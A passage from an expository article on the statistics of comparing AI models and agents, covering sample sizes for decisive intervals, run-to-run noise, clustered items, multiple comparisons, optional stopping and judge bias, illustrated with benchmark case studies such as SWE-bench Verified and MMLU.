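Many of the classifier comparisons ended undecided. An analyst can estimate the risk of an undecided result in advance from three numbers: the share of items on which the systems disagree, *s*, the true gap, *d*, and the value that the interval must lie above, *t*. The value of *t* is zero for showing that A is better, and the margin for showing that A is practically better.

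The lower end of a 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors below the observed difference, and in 20% of samples the observed difference is itself more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. For an 80% chance that the whole interval lies above *t*, the true gap must therefore exceed *t* by 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of items gives

$$N=\frac{2.80^2\,(s-d^2)}{(d-t)^2}$$

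Suppose that the systems disagree on 14% of items and that A truly leads by 4 points. It takes about 680 items for the interval to exclude zero, and about 2,720 for it to lie entirely above a 2-point margin. The second number is larger by a factor of (*d*/(*d* − *t*))², where *d* is the true lead and *t* is the margin. In this example, the factor is (4/2)² = 4.

Showing equivalence requires a slightly different calculation because the interval can cross either limit of the region. If the true gap is zero, the analyst can allow a 10% chance of failure on each side, which replaces 0.84 with 1.28. The margin must then equal 3.24 standard errors, which requires about 3,680 items.

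| True gap | Items to exclude zero | Items to clear the 2-point margin | Items to show equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | – | – | 3,680 |
| 1 point | 11,000 | – | 11,000 |
| 2 points | 2,740 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 2.5 points | 1,750 | 43,800 | – |
| 3 points | 1,210 | 10,900 | – |
| 4 points | 680 | 2,720 | – |
| 6 points | 300 | 670 | – |

When the true gap equals the 2-point margin, adding items narrows the interval but leaves it centred near 2 points. On any large benchmark, the interval will contain 2 points in about 95% of samples, so the comparison will be undecided. In the other 5%, the interval falls entirely above the margin about as often as entirely below it. If the margin is a company's break-even point, choosing wrongly costs the least in this situation.

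The number of items needed is roughly proportional to how often the two systems disagree, which varies a lot in practice. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares harnesses, the programs that give a coding model its prompts and tools, on the same 642 tasks. With the model Inkling, two harnesses disagreed on 91 tasks, or 14%. The difference was 5.8 points, with an interval from 2.9 to 8.6, which is entirely above a 2-point margin. With GLM-5.3, another pair disagreed on only 23 tasks, and the interval from −1.3 to 1.6 is entirely inside the region of practical equivalence, from −2 to 2. With the same margin, five of the nine comparisons would be undecided.

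Many agent benchmarks are smaller than this. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran one model under two harnesses on 80 tasks and found a difference of −1.25 points, with an interval from −10.0 to +7.5. Eighty tasks are enough to detect a very large difference, but not to establish equivalence within any margin a buyer is likely to want.

### More tasks or more runs?

Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words, did not make the runs identical. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens (words or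 parts of words), and then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". They then searched different places, and only one fixed the bug.

The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. At that level, two runs of the same agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time.

*WatchPoint* (2026) measures the same effect task by task. Two of its configurations differed only in what happened after a failed first attempt, so their first attempts should have had the same results. Those results differed on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports a similar result for 45 hard tasks. Switching harness changed the outcome on a median of 13% of them, and so did rerunning an unchanged setup.

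An interval based on one run per task already includes this noise, but a 14% rate of disagreement between A and B may then consist mostly of luck. If each system disagrees with itself on 11.5% of tasks when rerun, luck contributes 0.115 to the variance of the task-by-task differences. With a true gap of 4 points, that leaves only 0.14 − 0.115 − 0.0016 = 0.0234 for real variation between tasks. Averaging *K* runs per task divides only the first part:

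$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0234+0.115/K}{N}}$$

An 80% chance of clearing the 2-point margin then requires about 2,720 tasks run once, 910 tasks run five times, or 500 tasks run 55 times. With fewer than about 460 tasks, no number of runs is enough. Adding new tasks is a better use of the budget than repeating runs, but if the benchmark has a fixed set of tasks, the analyst can only add runs.

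Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that nine runs per agent give an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, and that 36 runs give the same chance of detecting a 1-point difference. These figures, like Hariri and colleagues' intervals, account only for noise between runs on a fixed set of items.

Repeated runs help most on tasks whose results vary from run to run. In *AgentLens* (2026), one model passed 15 of 32 test scenarios in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

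### What shifts many items at once?

Adding items averages out noise that is independent from item to item, but not effects that raise or lower a system's results on many items at once.

Training is one such source. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, leave it out of their intervals because they compare finished models. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model to deploy, but a researcher who claims that one training method beats another has to consider how results would vary with different random seeds. Suppose that retraining changes each system's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1 point. With one training run per method, the difference has a standard error of at least 1.4 points, however large the benchmark. A 4-point lead then has an interval from about 1.2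 to 6.8, which includes values below a 2-point margin.

The test environment can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. The success rate was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than under the strictest limits. Up to about three times the recommended allocation, extra memory mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it let the agent solve tasks in new ways, such as by installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

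Testing both systems on the same machines removes the part of this effect that they share. But if one agent writes lean code and the other installs large packages, the resource limit still partly determines which does better. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used the same method to calibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

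Time limits and missing tasks can also affect scores. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 runs that reached the time limit had already produced a working solution. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks when evaluating o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. A model's score on the full set could fall anywhere in a 4.6-point range, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 tasks.

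Adding more items also doesn't remove grading errors. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) finds that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the benchmark's tests. When a language model does the grading, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) finds that statistical tests on the model's raw scores produce too many false positives, even when the model agrees almost perfectly with human graders. Arawjo's software, evalstats, uses a sample of human grades to estimate the model's bias and correct for it.

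### A clustered benchmark that loses its verdict

On the small invented benchmark, A leads by 4.0 points with an interval from 1.7 to 6.3, so A is practically better with a 1-point margin. Suppose now that its 1,000 items are 200 passages with five questions each, and that A's advantage tends to occur on whole passages. If the item-by-item differences within a passage have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of

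$$1+(5-1)\times 0.3=2.2$$

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor, rising from 1.18 to 1.75 points, and the interval becomes 0.6 to 7.4. The interval still excludes zero but crosses the margin, so the verdict changes to "undecided". The 1,000 questions give about as much information as 455 independent ones.

In real data, the analyst doesn't need to assume a correlation. With *S* for A's wins minus B's wins on a passage and *m* for the number of questions in it, the method of Hong and colleagues reduces to

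$$\text{standard error}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{passages}}(S-m\,d)^2}$$

Squaring the totals gives clustered results extra weight. Three wins for A on three different passages add about 3 to the sum, while three on the same passage add nearly 9. Passages that are hard for both systems add little to the sum in a paired comparison, so the increase from clustering could be much smaller than Miller found for a single model's score on DROP.

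### Ten systems make 45 pairs

If ten systems are equally good and an analyst tests all 45 pairs at the 5% level, about two pairs will differ significantly by chance. The chance of at least one false finding is about 63%. This is lower than the 90% expected from independent comparisons because each system's scores are used in nine of the comparisons.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Each interval then extends 3.26 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, and if the true gap is 4 points, showing that it exceeds the 2-point margin takes about 5,800 items instead of 2,720. Arawjo considers this correction needlessly strict for systems tested on the same items. evalstats widens the pairwise intervals so that they hold simultaneously, and puts systems it can't distinguish in the same band.

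Even a comparison of two systems can involve many hidden comparisons. Arjmandi's overall difference of −1.25 points combined a 9.0-point deficit on 61 repository tasks with a 23.7-point lead on 19 contest tasks. The contrast between the two task groups had a p-value of 0.003, but Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the data and says the contrast needs a new study.

Selection also inflates the winner's score. Suppose the ten equal systems each answer 1,000 items and each pair disagrees on 14% of them. On average, the top scorer will exceed its true accuracy by 1.3 points and lead the bottom scorer by 2.6. Retesting the winner and its rivals on new items removes this bias if the analyst reports only the new results.

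### Do Bayesian methods make corrections unnecessary?

Putting a flat prior on each pair separately doesn't help, because the intervals hardly change and the same pairs would appear to differ.

The margin greatly reduces false positives when the systems are equal. On the 1,000-item benchmark, an observed lead must be at least 4.3 points for its whole interval to lie above a 2-point margin. The chance that any of the 45 pairs reaches this is about 1%, compared with 63% for a test against zero. However, the margin doesn't protect against the added risk from repeated comparisons when true differences are close to it. If A truly leads each of nine rivals by exactly 2 points, it isn't practically better than any of them, but the chance of declaring it practically better than at least one is about 13%. The margin also doesn't correct the winner's inflated estimate.

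Shrinkage, as in the hierarchical model for classifiers, addresses the inflated estimate. If the ten systems' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the top scorer's observed accuracy will be about 2.0 points above average, but its true accuracy only 1.2 points above. A joint model of all ten systems shrinks the estimate by the right amount on average, without a correction for the number of pairs compared.

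Shrinkage works only if the model assumes roughly the right distribution for the true accuracies. Suppose nine systems are equal and the tenth is 4 points better. A model that assumes a bell-shaped distribution would typically shrink that lead to about 2.8 points, which could change a correct "practically better" to "undecided". Shrinkage also gives no guarantee about how often the analyst will make a false claim for a particular set of systems.

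An informative prior can even determine the verdict. In an example by Longjohn and colleagues, model B is truly 2.5 points better than model A on one of three tasks and equal on the others. Resampling the data gives an interval for B's average lead of −1.0 to 5.9 points. Their Bayesian model gives 0.3 to 2.1, and they credit it with correctly concluding that B is better. But their priors already put B 2.5 points ahead on all three tasks, with as much weight as 4,000 questions per task. Equally strong priors centred on 50% for both models would give an interval of about −0.7 to 1.0, which includes zero and so gives no verdict.

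### Stopping when the verdict arrives

Evaluators who pay for every run have a reason to check results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. The statistician I. J. Good, quoted in *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), pointed out that anyone who keeps sampling and testing long enough can reach an arbitrarily small p-value, even if the null hypothesis is true.

Kruschke (2013), in *Optional stopping in data collection*, simulated optional stopping with coin flips, treating a probability of heads from 0.45 to 0.55 as fair in practice. When he checked after every flip and stopped as soon as the HDI rule allowed a decision, he wrongly rejected a fair coin roughly 20% to 25% of the time. The rate levelled off because the interval eventually became narrow enough to fit inside the region, so the remaining sequences all ended in "equivalent". When the coin was biased, stopping at a decision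 also exaggerated the bias, because a run of extreme results ends the sampling.

The error rate can be higher than this. If A's true lead is exactly 2 points, Good's argument applies to the margin instead of zero, so the interval will eventually exclude 2 points. At least half the time, the whole interval will lie above 2 points, and the analyst will wrongly declare A practically better.

Bayesians often reply that the posterior means the same thing whatever made the analyst stop. In a comment on *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2018), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Carlos Ungil suggests that the bias may disappear if the simulated true effects come from the prior. This is right on average over many comparisons, but only if the prior resembles the real differences between systems. Under the flat prior on the four outcomes, a lead of 30 points is unremarkable, so that prior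 does little to reduce the bias when someone compares neighbours on a leaderboard.

Kruschke recommends stopping when the HDI reaches a preset width, whatever the result. In the simulations, this rule did not noticeably exaggerate the coin's bias. Hariri and colleagues similarly propose adding runs until the intervals are narrow enough. Others can't tell from the data whether the analyst chose the width beforehand, so the analyst should put it on record before the first result.

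NannyML's *HDI+ROPE (with minimum precision)*, the documentation for a model-monitoring product, combines the two approaches by applying the HDI rule only once the interval has narrowed to a preset width. This prevents a verdict from four heads in a row. But an analyst who reaches that width without a verdict, and then keeps collecting data until there is one, brings back some of the original problem.

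The interval also has to be narrow enough to allow a verdict. Kruschke's simulations used a target width of 80% of the region's width, which would be 3.2 points for a 2-point margin. If the systems disagree on 14% of items, reaching that width takes about 2,100 items. The analyst would then have only a 38% chance of finding equivalence if the true gap were zero, and a 69% chance of finding A practically better if the gap were 4 points. A width of 2.4 points takes about 3,680 items and raises these chances to 80% and 90%. If the systems disagree on 7% of items instead, the analyst will reach the same width with half as many items.

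## How have margins been used for language models and agents?

Most close ranks on agent leaderboards are undecided. Huang compared all 45 pairs of the ten highest-scoring submissions to SWE-bench Verified, checking each pair for a winner with a 2-point margin. Five pairs had a stable winner, one result depended on the mix of tasks, and 39 were unresolved. These counts use Huang's lenient rule, which only requires the interval to exclude zero and the estimated lead to reach 2 points. Under the HDI rule, at most six pairs could have had a practical winner.

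The 500 tasks come from 12 software repositories, some of which supply far more tasks than others. Huang gave each repository equal weight, so the scores behind these verdicts differ from the published ones. The reweighting changed 31 of the 45 gaps by at least 2 points and 7 by at least 5. One submission that solved 79.2% of the tasks dropped to 76.8%, behind another that went from 78.8% to 78.0%.

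Weighting repositories equally also makes the scores less precise, because a repository with few tasks counts as much as one with many. The 95% interval for the first submission runs from 69.0% to 83.3%, about as wide as an interval from 130 equally weighted tasks. A comparison based on the benchmark's own mix of tasks might therefore separate a few more pairs of submissions.

The margin probably had little effect. With 500 equally weighted tasks, any lead whose interval excludes zero is larger than 2 points, unless the two submissions disagree on fewer than about 5% of the tasks. Most of the 39 pairs must have been unresolved because there was too little data to tell which submission was ahead.

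Even the five stable results are weak evidence for a ranking, since about two of the 45 pairs would differ significantly by chance if all ten submissions were equally good. When Huang widened the intervals to hold for all 45 pairs at once, none excluded zero. A buyer who picked two agents in advance could still use the ordinary interval for that pair, but someone searching the top ten for a winner needs the wider ones.

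Other leaderboards gave mixed results. All six pairs among four agents on tau2-bench were unresolved, as were 10 of 28 pairs on DataAgentBench, which tests agents on data questions. All 66 pairs among the top twelve on the Open Agent leaderboard were stable, but the check could not include uncertainty from individual tasks because that leaderboard publishes only aggregate scores.

Run settings can change an agent's score by far more than the margin used to compare agents. On tau2-bench's telecom tasks, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four settings, so a 2-point margin means little unless both agents ran under the same setting.

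### Who decides whether an agent succeeded?

AgentRewardBench contains recorded attempts by four web-browsing agents, with experts' judgements of whether each attempt succeeded. It also includes automatic labels from a functional evaluator and from GPT-4o-mini, a language model used as a judge. In Huang's analysis of 1,302 attempts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under the experts' labels, but GPT-4o ranked first under GPT-4o-mini's.

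The functional evaluator missed 42% of the successes and underestimated the overall success rate by 8.6 points. GPT-4o-mini accepted 18% of the failures and overestimated the rate by 7.9 points. These errors differed between agents, so they did not fully cancel in comparisons, and each automatic source reversed the order of one of the six pairs.

A small bias in the judge is enough to change the winner. Under the experts' labels, Claude scores 30.0% and GPT-4o 27.6% when the three groups of tasks that all four agents attempted are weighted equally. A judge that overstated GPT-4o's score by 2.4 points more than Claude's would erase the lead.

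Claude's lead is also close to the margin. When Huang varied the weights of the three groups 1,000 times, Claude stayed first every time, but its lead was 1.65 points or less in a tenth of the variations.

An analyst who has both automatic and expert labels can estimate how they differ and correct for the difference. After this correction, both automatic sources gave an average success rate within 0.1 percentage points of the experts' 27.8%. Most leaderboards publish no expert labels, so their users can't make this correction.

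### Do the labels recover a known answer?

Huang also tested the procedure on simulated agents whose true success rates were known. Each scenario had two agents, four groups of tasks and 300 repetitions. The procedure gave the right label in at least 98% of repetitions when one agent was clearly better, when the winner depended on the task mix, when one agent had no results for a group, and when expert and automatic labels disagreed. It did slightly worse when the true gap was below the margin, as reported above.

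An earlier version of the procedure flagged a pair as dependent on the task mix whenever reweighting changed the estimated gap by more than 2 points. This wrongly flagged 47 of 300 repetitions in which one agent was better in every group. Huang then required the lower end of an interval for the change to exceed 2 points, which cut the errors to about 1 in 300.

The same reasoning supports comparing the margin with the lower end of the interval for A's lead rather than with the estimate.

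### Eight gaps between models on MMLU

The margin can make more difference on a much larger benchmark. Chandrahas compared nine language models using their published accuracies on MMLU's 14,042 questions. The accuracies ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Chandrahas tested all 36 pairs and corrected the p-values for the number of tests. Five of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were significant. All five exceed 1 percentage point, and three exceed 2.

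An observed gap above the margin doesn't establish a practical difference. The table also gives a 95% interval for each gap, calculated from the published accuracies, and the result of applying the HDI rule to that interval. With this many questions, the HDI under a flat prior would be almost identical to the interval shown.

| Neighbours, better model first | Gap in points | Significant after correction | 95% interval | Verdict, 1-point margin | Verdict, 2-point margin |
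|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | no | 0.2 to 2.4 | undecided | undecided |
| Mixtral 8x22B, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | yes | 5.2 to 7.2 | practically better | practically better |
| Nemotron-4 340B, Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 | yes | 4.8 to 6.6 | practically better | practically better |
| Llama 3 70B, Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | no | 0.1 to 1.9 | undecided | equivalent |
| GPT-4, Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | yes | 0.7 to 2.3 | undecided | undecided |
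| Llama 3 405B, GPT-4 | 2.2 | yes | 1.4 to 3.0 | practically better | undecided |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B | 1.8 | yes | 1.05 to 2.55 | practically better | undecided |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 0.8 | no | 0.1 to 1.5 | undecided | equivalent |

With a 2-point margin, two of the three non-significant gaps are classed as equivalent. The data were enough to show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were within 2 points of each other, which could not be concluded from the p-value alone. GPT-4's lead over Llama 3 70B is statistically significant but undecided under both margins.

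These intervals are not corrected for the number of pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs, only the two largest gaps would still have intervals entirely above even the 1-point margin. The result for GPT-4o over Llama 3 405B is fragile even without the correction, because its interval starts at 1.05 and the published accuracies are rounded to a tenth of a point.

The intervals treat the two models as if they had answered different questions, because nobody has published the item-level results. Paired intervals would probably be narrower and settle more of the comparisons. They would not help if the models ran under different conditions, though, and Chandrahas notes that the source doesn't specify whether all nine figures came from the same test set-up.

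### Language models on software-engineering text

Peña and Herbold applied a region of practical equivalence and the Bayesian signed-rank test to language models directly. They fine-tuned 22 open models, meaning that they trained them further on each task, and prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without further training. The tasks include deciding whether an issue report describes a bug and estimating how much work a feature will take. They compared the models on 20 tasks and sorted them into four tiers:

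| Tier | Models | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 families | 73% to 76% |
| 2 | most other fine-tuned models | 71% to 73% |
| 3 | StarCoder2 7B, and an older method based on word counts | 68% and 65% |
| 4 | prompted GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the remaining models | 57% to 63% |

The boundary between the top two tiers is uncertain. The probability that GPT-2 XL outperforms a second-tier model is above 90% for most of these models, but only 53% to 71% for four, including CodeLlama 7B, whose average is 4.1 points lower than GPT-2 XL's. Peña and Herbold accept that they can't make firm statistical claims here. These probabilities come from the signed-rank test, so 90% means that a practical lead was the most likely outcome in 90% of draws.

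They attribute the uncertainty to the large variation in each model's scores from task to task. This is partly right, because that variation widens the region of practical equivalence under the usual convention. But the main influence is how much the gap between the two models' scores varies between tasks, since difficulty shared by both models cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

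Peña and Herbold advise practitioners to fine-tune an open model for such tasks rather than prompt a proprietary one. With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged 60.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59.2%, below the word-count method's 64.5%. But the prompts were deliberately simple, and both models are now far behind the best available, so these scores are weak evidence of how well prompting a current model would work.

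A bigger limitation is that the study trained each model only once. The large version of RoBERTa averaged 57.4% and the base version 71.1%, and Peña and Herbold suspect they had not fine-tuned the large one well enough. If better training settings could close most of that 14-point gap, they would matter far more than any margin of 1 or 2 points.

### Equal averages do not make models interchangeable

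A comparison of averages can hide large differences on individual tasks. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, compared GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on the 80 opening prompts of MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. They generated 50 answers per prompt and estimated, for each prompt, the probability that the judge would prefer GPT-4o mini.

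This probability averaged about one half, so the models look equivalent overall, but results varied by prompt. The judge preferred GPT-4o mini with a probability above 75% on 23 prompts and GPT-4.1 nano on about 20 others. Neither model won consistently on the remaining 37 or so.

For someone who must use one model for everything, and whose prompts resemble MT-Bench's, the average is the right basis for the decision. A company that can send each prompt to a different model has a better option. If it knew which model was stronger on each prompt, it would get the preferred answer at least

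$$\frac{23\times 0.75+20\times 0.75+37\times 0.5}{80}\approx 63\%$$

of the time, instead of about 50%. The company would have to recognise such prompts in advance, and Kher and colleagues didn't test whether this is possible.

Their probabilities also apply only to these 80 prompts, because the analysis accounts for the noise between runs but not for the choice of prompts. An analyst who wants to claim broader equivalence could report the difference separately for several kinds of task, each with its own interval and margin.

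### How many leads support a claim to be the state of the art?

Authors often call a model "state of the art" because it has the highest average. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a conference paper on such claims, reports that the phrase appears in the abstracts of more than 30% of papers at many major AI conferences. To see how well leaderboards support it, Oh compared up to 20 top models on each of ten leaderboards, about 1,700 pairs in all. A lead counted as fragile if it failed any of three tests:

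- The average lead must exceed 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- The leader must win on more than 60% of tasks.
- Reversing the ranking must require removing more than a fifth of the tasks.

The share of fragile leads ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a time-series forecasting benchmark that measures squared errors. On LiveBench, another language-model benchmark, it was 44%. On MMLU, fragile leads were most common among the top ten models, where claims to be the best are usually made.

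The third test is stricter than it sounds, because it removes the tasks on which the leader does best. If the leads across tasks follow a bell curve, removing the best fifth lowers the average lead by about 0.35 standard deviations, so the original lead must be larger than that to pass. A lead of this size would also pass the other two tests. On MMLU's 57 subjects, a lead is statistically significant above about 0.26 standard deviations, so a lead between those two values is significant but fails the third test.

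None of the three tests measures practical significance. A model that beat its rival by 0.1 points on every subject would pass them all, although hardly anyone would switch models for that. A margin in points would rule out such a small gain, but it would not show that a 3-point average lead came from two unusual tasks, so the two kinds of check complement each other.

Oh applies the thresholds to the observed scores, without an interval, so some leads must be misclassified by chance. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, but when Oh varied one at a time, at least 30% of the MMLU leads remained fragile. When the evidence is narrow, Oh recommends writing "ranks first on this benchmark" and reporting the share of tasks won and the size of the lead.

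### Who reports an HDI and a margin together?

*Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) combined a highest density interval with a region of practical equivalence of ±1 point to compare the accuracies of two language-processing systems. This combination still seems to be rare. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics, and using a margin requires a further step.

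*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining people with AI, rather than models. In one procedure, a person and an AI judge a case independently and a second person breaks any tie. In the usual arrangement, the AI advises one person, who then decides. Over ten datasets, the tie-breaking procedure was 4.45 points more accurate, with a 95% HDI from 3.73 to 5.27. The whole interval lies above the paper's 1-point margin, so the procedure is "practically better" under the HDI rule.

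Berger and colleagues judge their other results more leniently. For the most accurate third of people, the lead was 1.9 points with an HDI from 0.6 to 3.2, and 92% of the posterior lay above the margin. They describe the procedure as superior for this group too, but both the HDI rule and the 95% probability rule would leave the comparison undecided. They also write that the procedure outperformed AI advice on all ten datasets, although on the beer reviews dataset the probability of a lead above 1 point was no more than 50%.

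The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has built software that could make such analyses easier. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models to evaluation results, which often have several levels, such as repeated runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. According to the UK AISI documentation, it is designed for logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation software.

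*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignore hierarchical structure give biased estimates and can suggest differences that aren't there. It calls hierarchical models "largely absent from AI evaluation practice". NIST found that a similar class of models gave about the same accuracy estimates as simpler methods and measured uncertainty more efficiently, but required more assumptions.

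Models for right-or-wrong results usually express effects in log-odds, so the analyst has to convert each posterior draw into a difference in accuracy before applying a margin in points. An effect of 0.2 on the log-odds scale raises accuracy by 5 points for a system with 50% accuracy but by only 0.9 points for one with 95%.

Evaluators who do state a margin often use a confidence interval. NOLLI and the electricity-grid study used one to test for equivalence, and Brom and Weigang used one to test for non-inferiority. With their 2-point margin, Brom and Weigang measured how many labelled examples the open model Laya needed to be less than 2 points worse than the proprietary model Jev. Laya needed between 250 and 8,000 examples, depending on the subject, but no number they tried was enough on LIAR2, a set of political statements to check for truthfulness. This is more useful to a developer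 than a ranking because it shows how many labelled examples they would need to replace Jev with Laya.

### Why evalstats uses frequentist methods

Arawjo's evalstats package reports confidence intervals and p-values, partly because many researchers and publication venues expect p-values and familiar tests. The package is meant to improve researchers' analyses without requiring them to change their approach to statistics. The choice also rests on simulations of small evaluations, which Arawjo used to select the default methods by comparing how often each one went wrong.

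For paired right-or-wrong results, an interval by Bonett and Price performed best. It had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and it ran much faster. The Bayesian method's performance got worse beyond about 125 items. Arawjo does not oppose Bayesian methods in general, and evalstats uses one by default for paired scores on rating scales, although it labels the result a confidence interval.

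This finding is not a reason to avoid the HDI. The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary item that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, then applies the usual normal formula. The flat prior on the four outcomes adds the same two items and two on which the systems agree. The results are therefore very similar, even on the smallest invented benchmark:

| Items | Bonett–Price 95% interval | 95% HDI, flat prior |
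|---|---|---|
| 50 | −8 to 16 points | −8 to 15 points |
| 1,000 | 1.7 to 6.3 points | 1.7 to 6.3 points |

An evalstats user can compare the printed interval with a margin and reach almost the same conclusion as with the HDI. The package's written summary is easier to misread, because it labels systems "tied" when it can't distinguish them. On a benchmark of 80 right-or-wrong items, two systems that disagree on 14% of the items could score 8 points apart and still be labeled tied.
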